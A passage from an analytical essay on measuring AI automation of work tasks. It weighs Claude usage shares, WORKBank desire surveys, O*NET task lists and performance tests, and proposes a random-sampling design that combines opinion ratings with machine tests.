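They may be right, but the 1.26% is weak evidence for it. O*NET lists tasks for around 800 occupations, so any ten would account for about 1.25% of use if it were spread evenly. The figure is low compared with programming's share, but whether it is low for ten ordinary occupations depends on how many people work in them. If they employ 0.5% of the workforce, their workers use Claude more than average, and if they employ 5%, far less.

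The comparison also sets people's desire for an AI that does a whole task against chatbot use from before most people had access to agents. A tax preparer who wanted software to schedule all her appointments had little reason to use a chatbot for it.

Newer data show that use is becoming less concentrated in a few tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Coding was still the largest use, at 35%. These figures don't show whether use has spread to the tasks that people most want to hand over. Since WORKBank and Anthropic both use O*NET's tasks, researchers could check this by comparing desire for automation with use per worker across all 844 tasks. That would be more informative than a total for ten occupations.

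A second round of WORKBank would show whether people's wishes change once they have used agents. The news on Shao and colleagues' project page up to May 2026 covers follow-on work such as *JobBench* but no repeat of the survey. Ghia and colleagues reused the desire question, but a higher average in their data could come from their different selection of tasks as easily as from a change in people's wishes. For automatability, Germany's Institute for Employment Research is a better model, since it has re-rated the tasks of the country's occupations every few years.

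### Why opinion ratings are still needed

Performance tests take a lot of work and cover only part of the economy. The MIT study needed more than 60,000 grades, and its first wave covered just over half of the qualifying tasks, all of which were at least partly text-based. Duckworth and colleagues asked 156 people one question about each task and got ratings for roofers, dishwashers and bus drivers, as well as for lawyers and web developers. Testing whether a machine can do roofing would require a working robot and a roof to try it on, and for activities such as moving patients, a failed test could injure someone. For most physical work, informed opinion is the only evidence researchers can collect on a large scale.

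A performance test can't measure what people want, either. It can show that a machine writes a good newsletter, but not whether the editor wants to stop writing it. How much people use AI is also a poor measure of what they want, since some use it only because their employer requires it, while others would like to use it but aren't allowed to. Ranjit and colleagues asked workers which traits they want AI to have and developers which traits they intend to build. Measuring output could not have revealed a mismatch between the two.

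Opinions and tests work best together. Suppose a panel has rated 1,000 activities on the Oxford scale. Researchers could pick 25 at random from each of the four ratings and test machines on those 100. If machines pass on 90% of the activities rated 4, 60% of those rated 3, 30% of those rated 2 and 10% of those rated 1, readers can roughly estimate what share of the 900 untested activities machines could do at each rating. With 25 tests per rating, each percentage could be off by up to 20 points, so the results would clearly separate the 4s from the 1s but only just separate the 3s from the 2s.

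Testers have to choose the activities at random, because otherwise they would tend to pick ones they expect machines to do well. Repeating the same 100 tests a year later would show how outdated the ratings had become.
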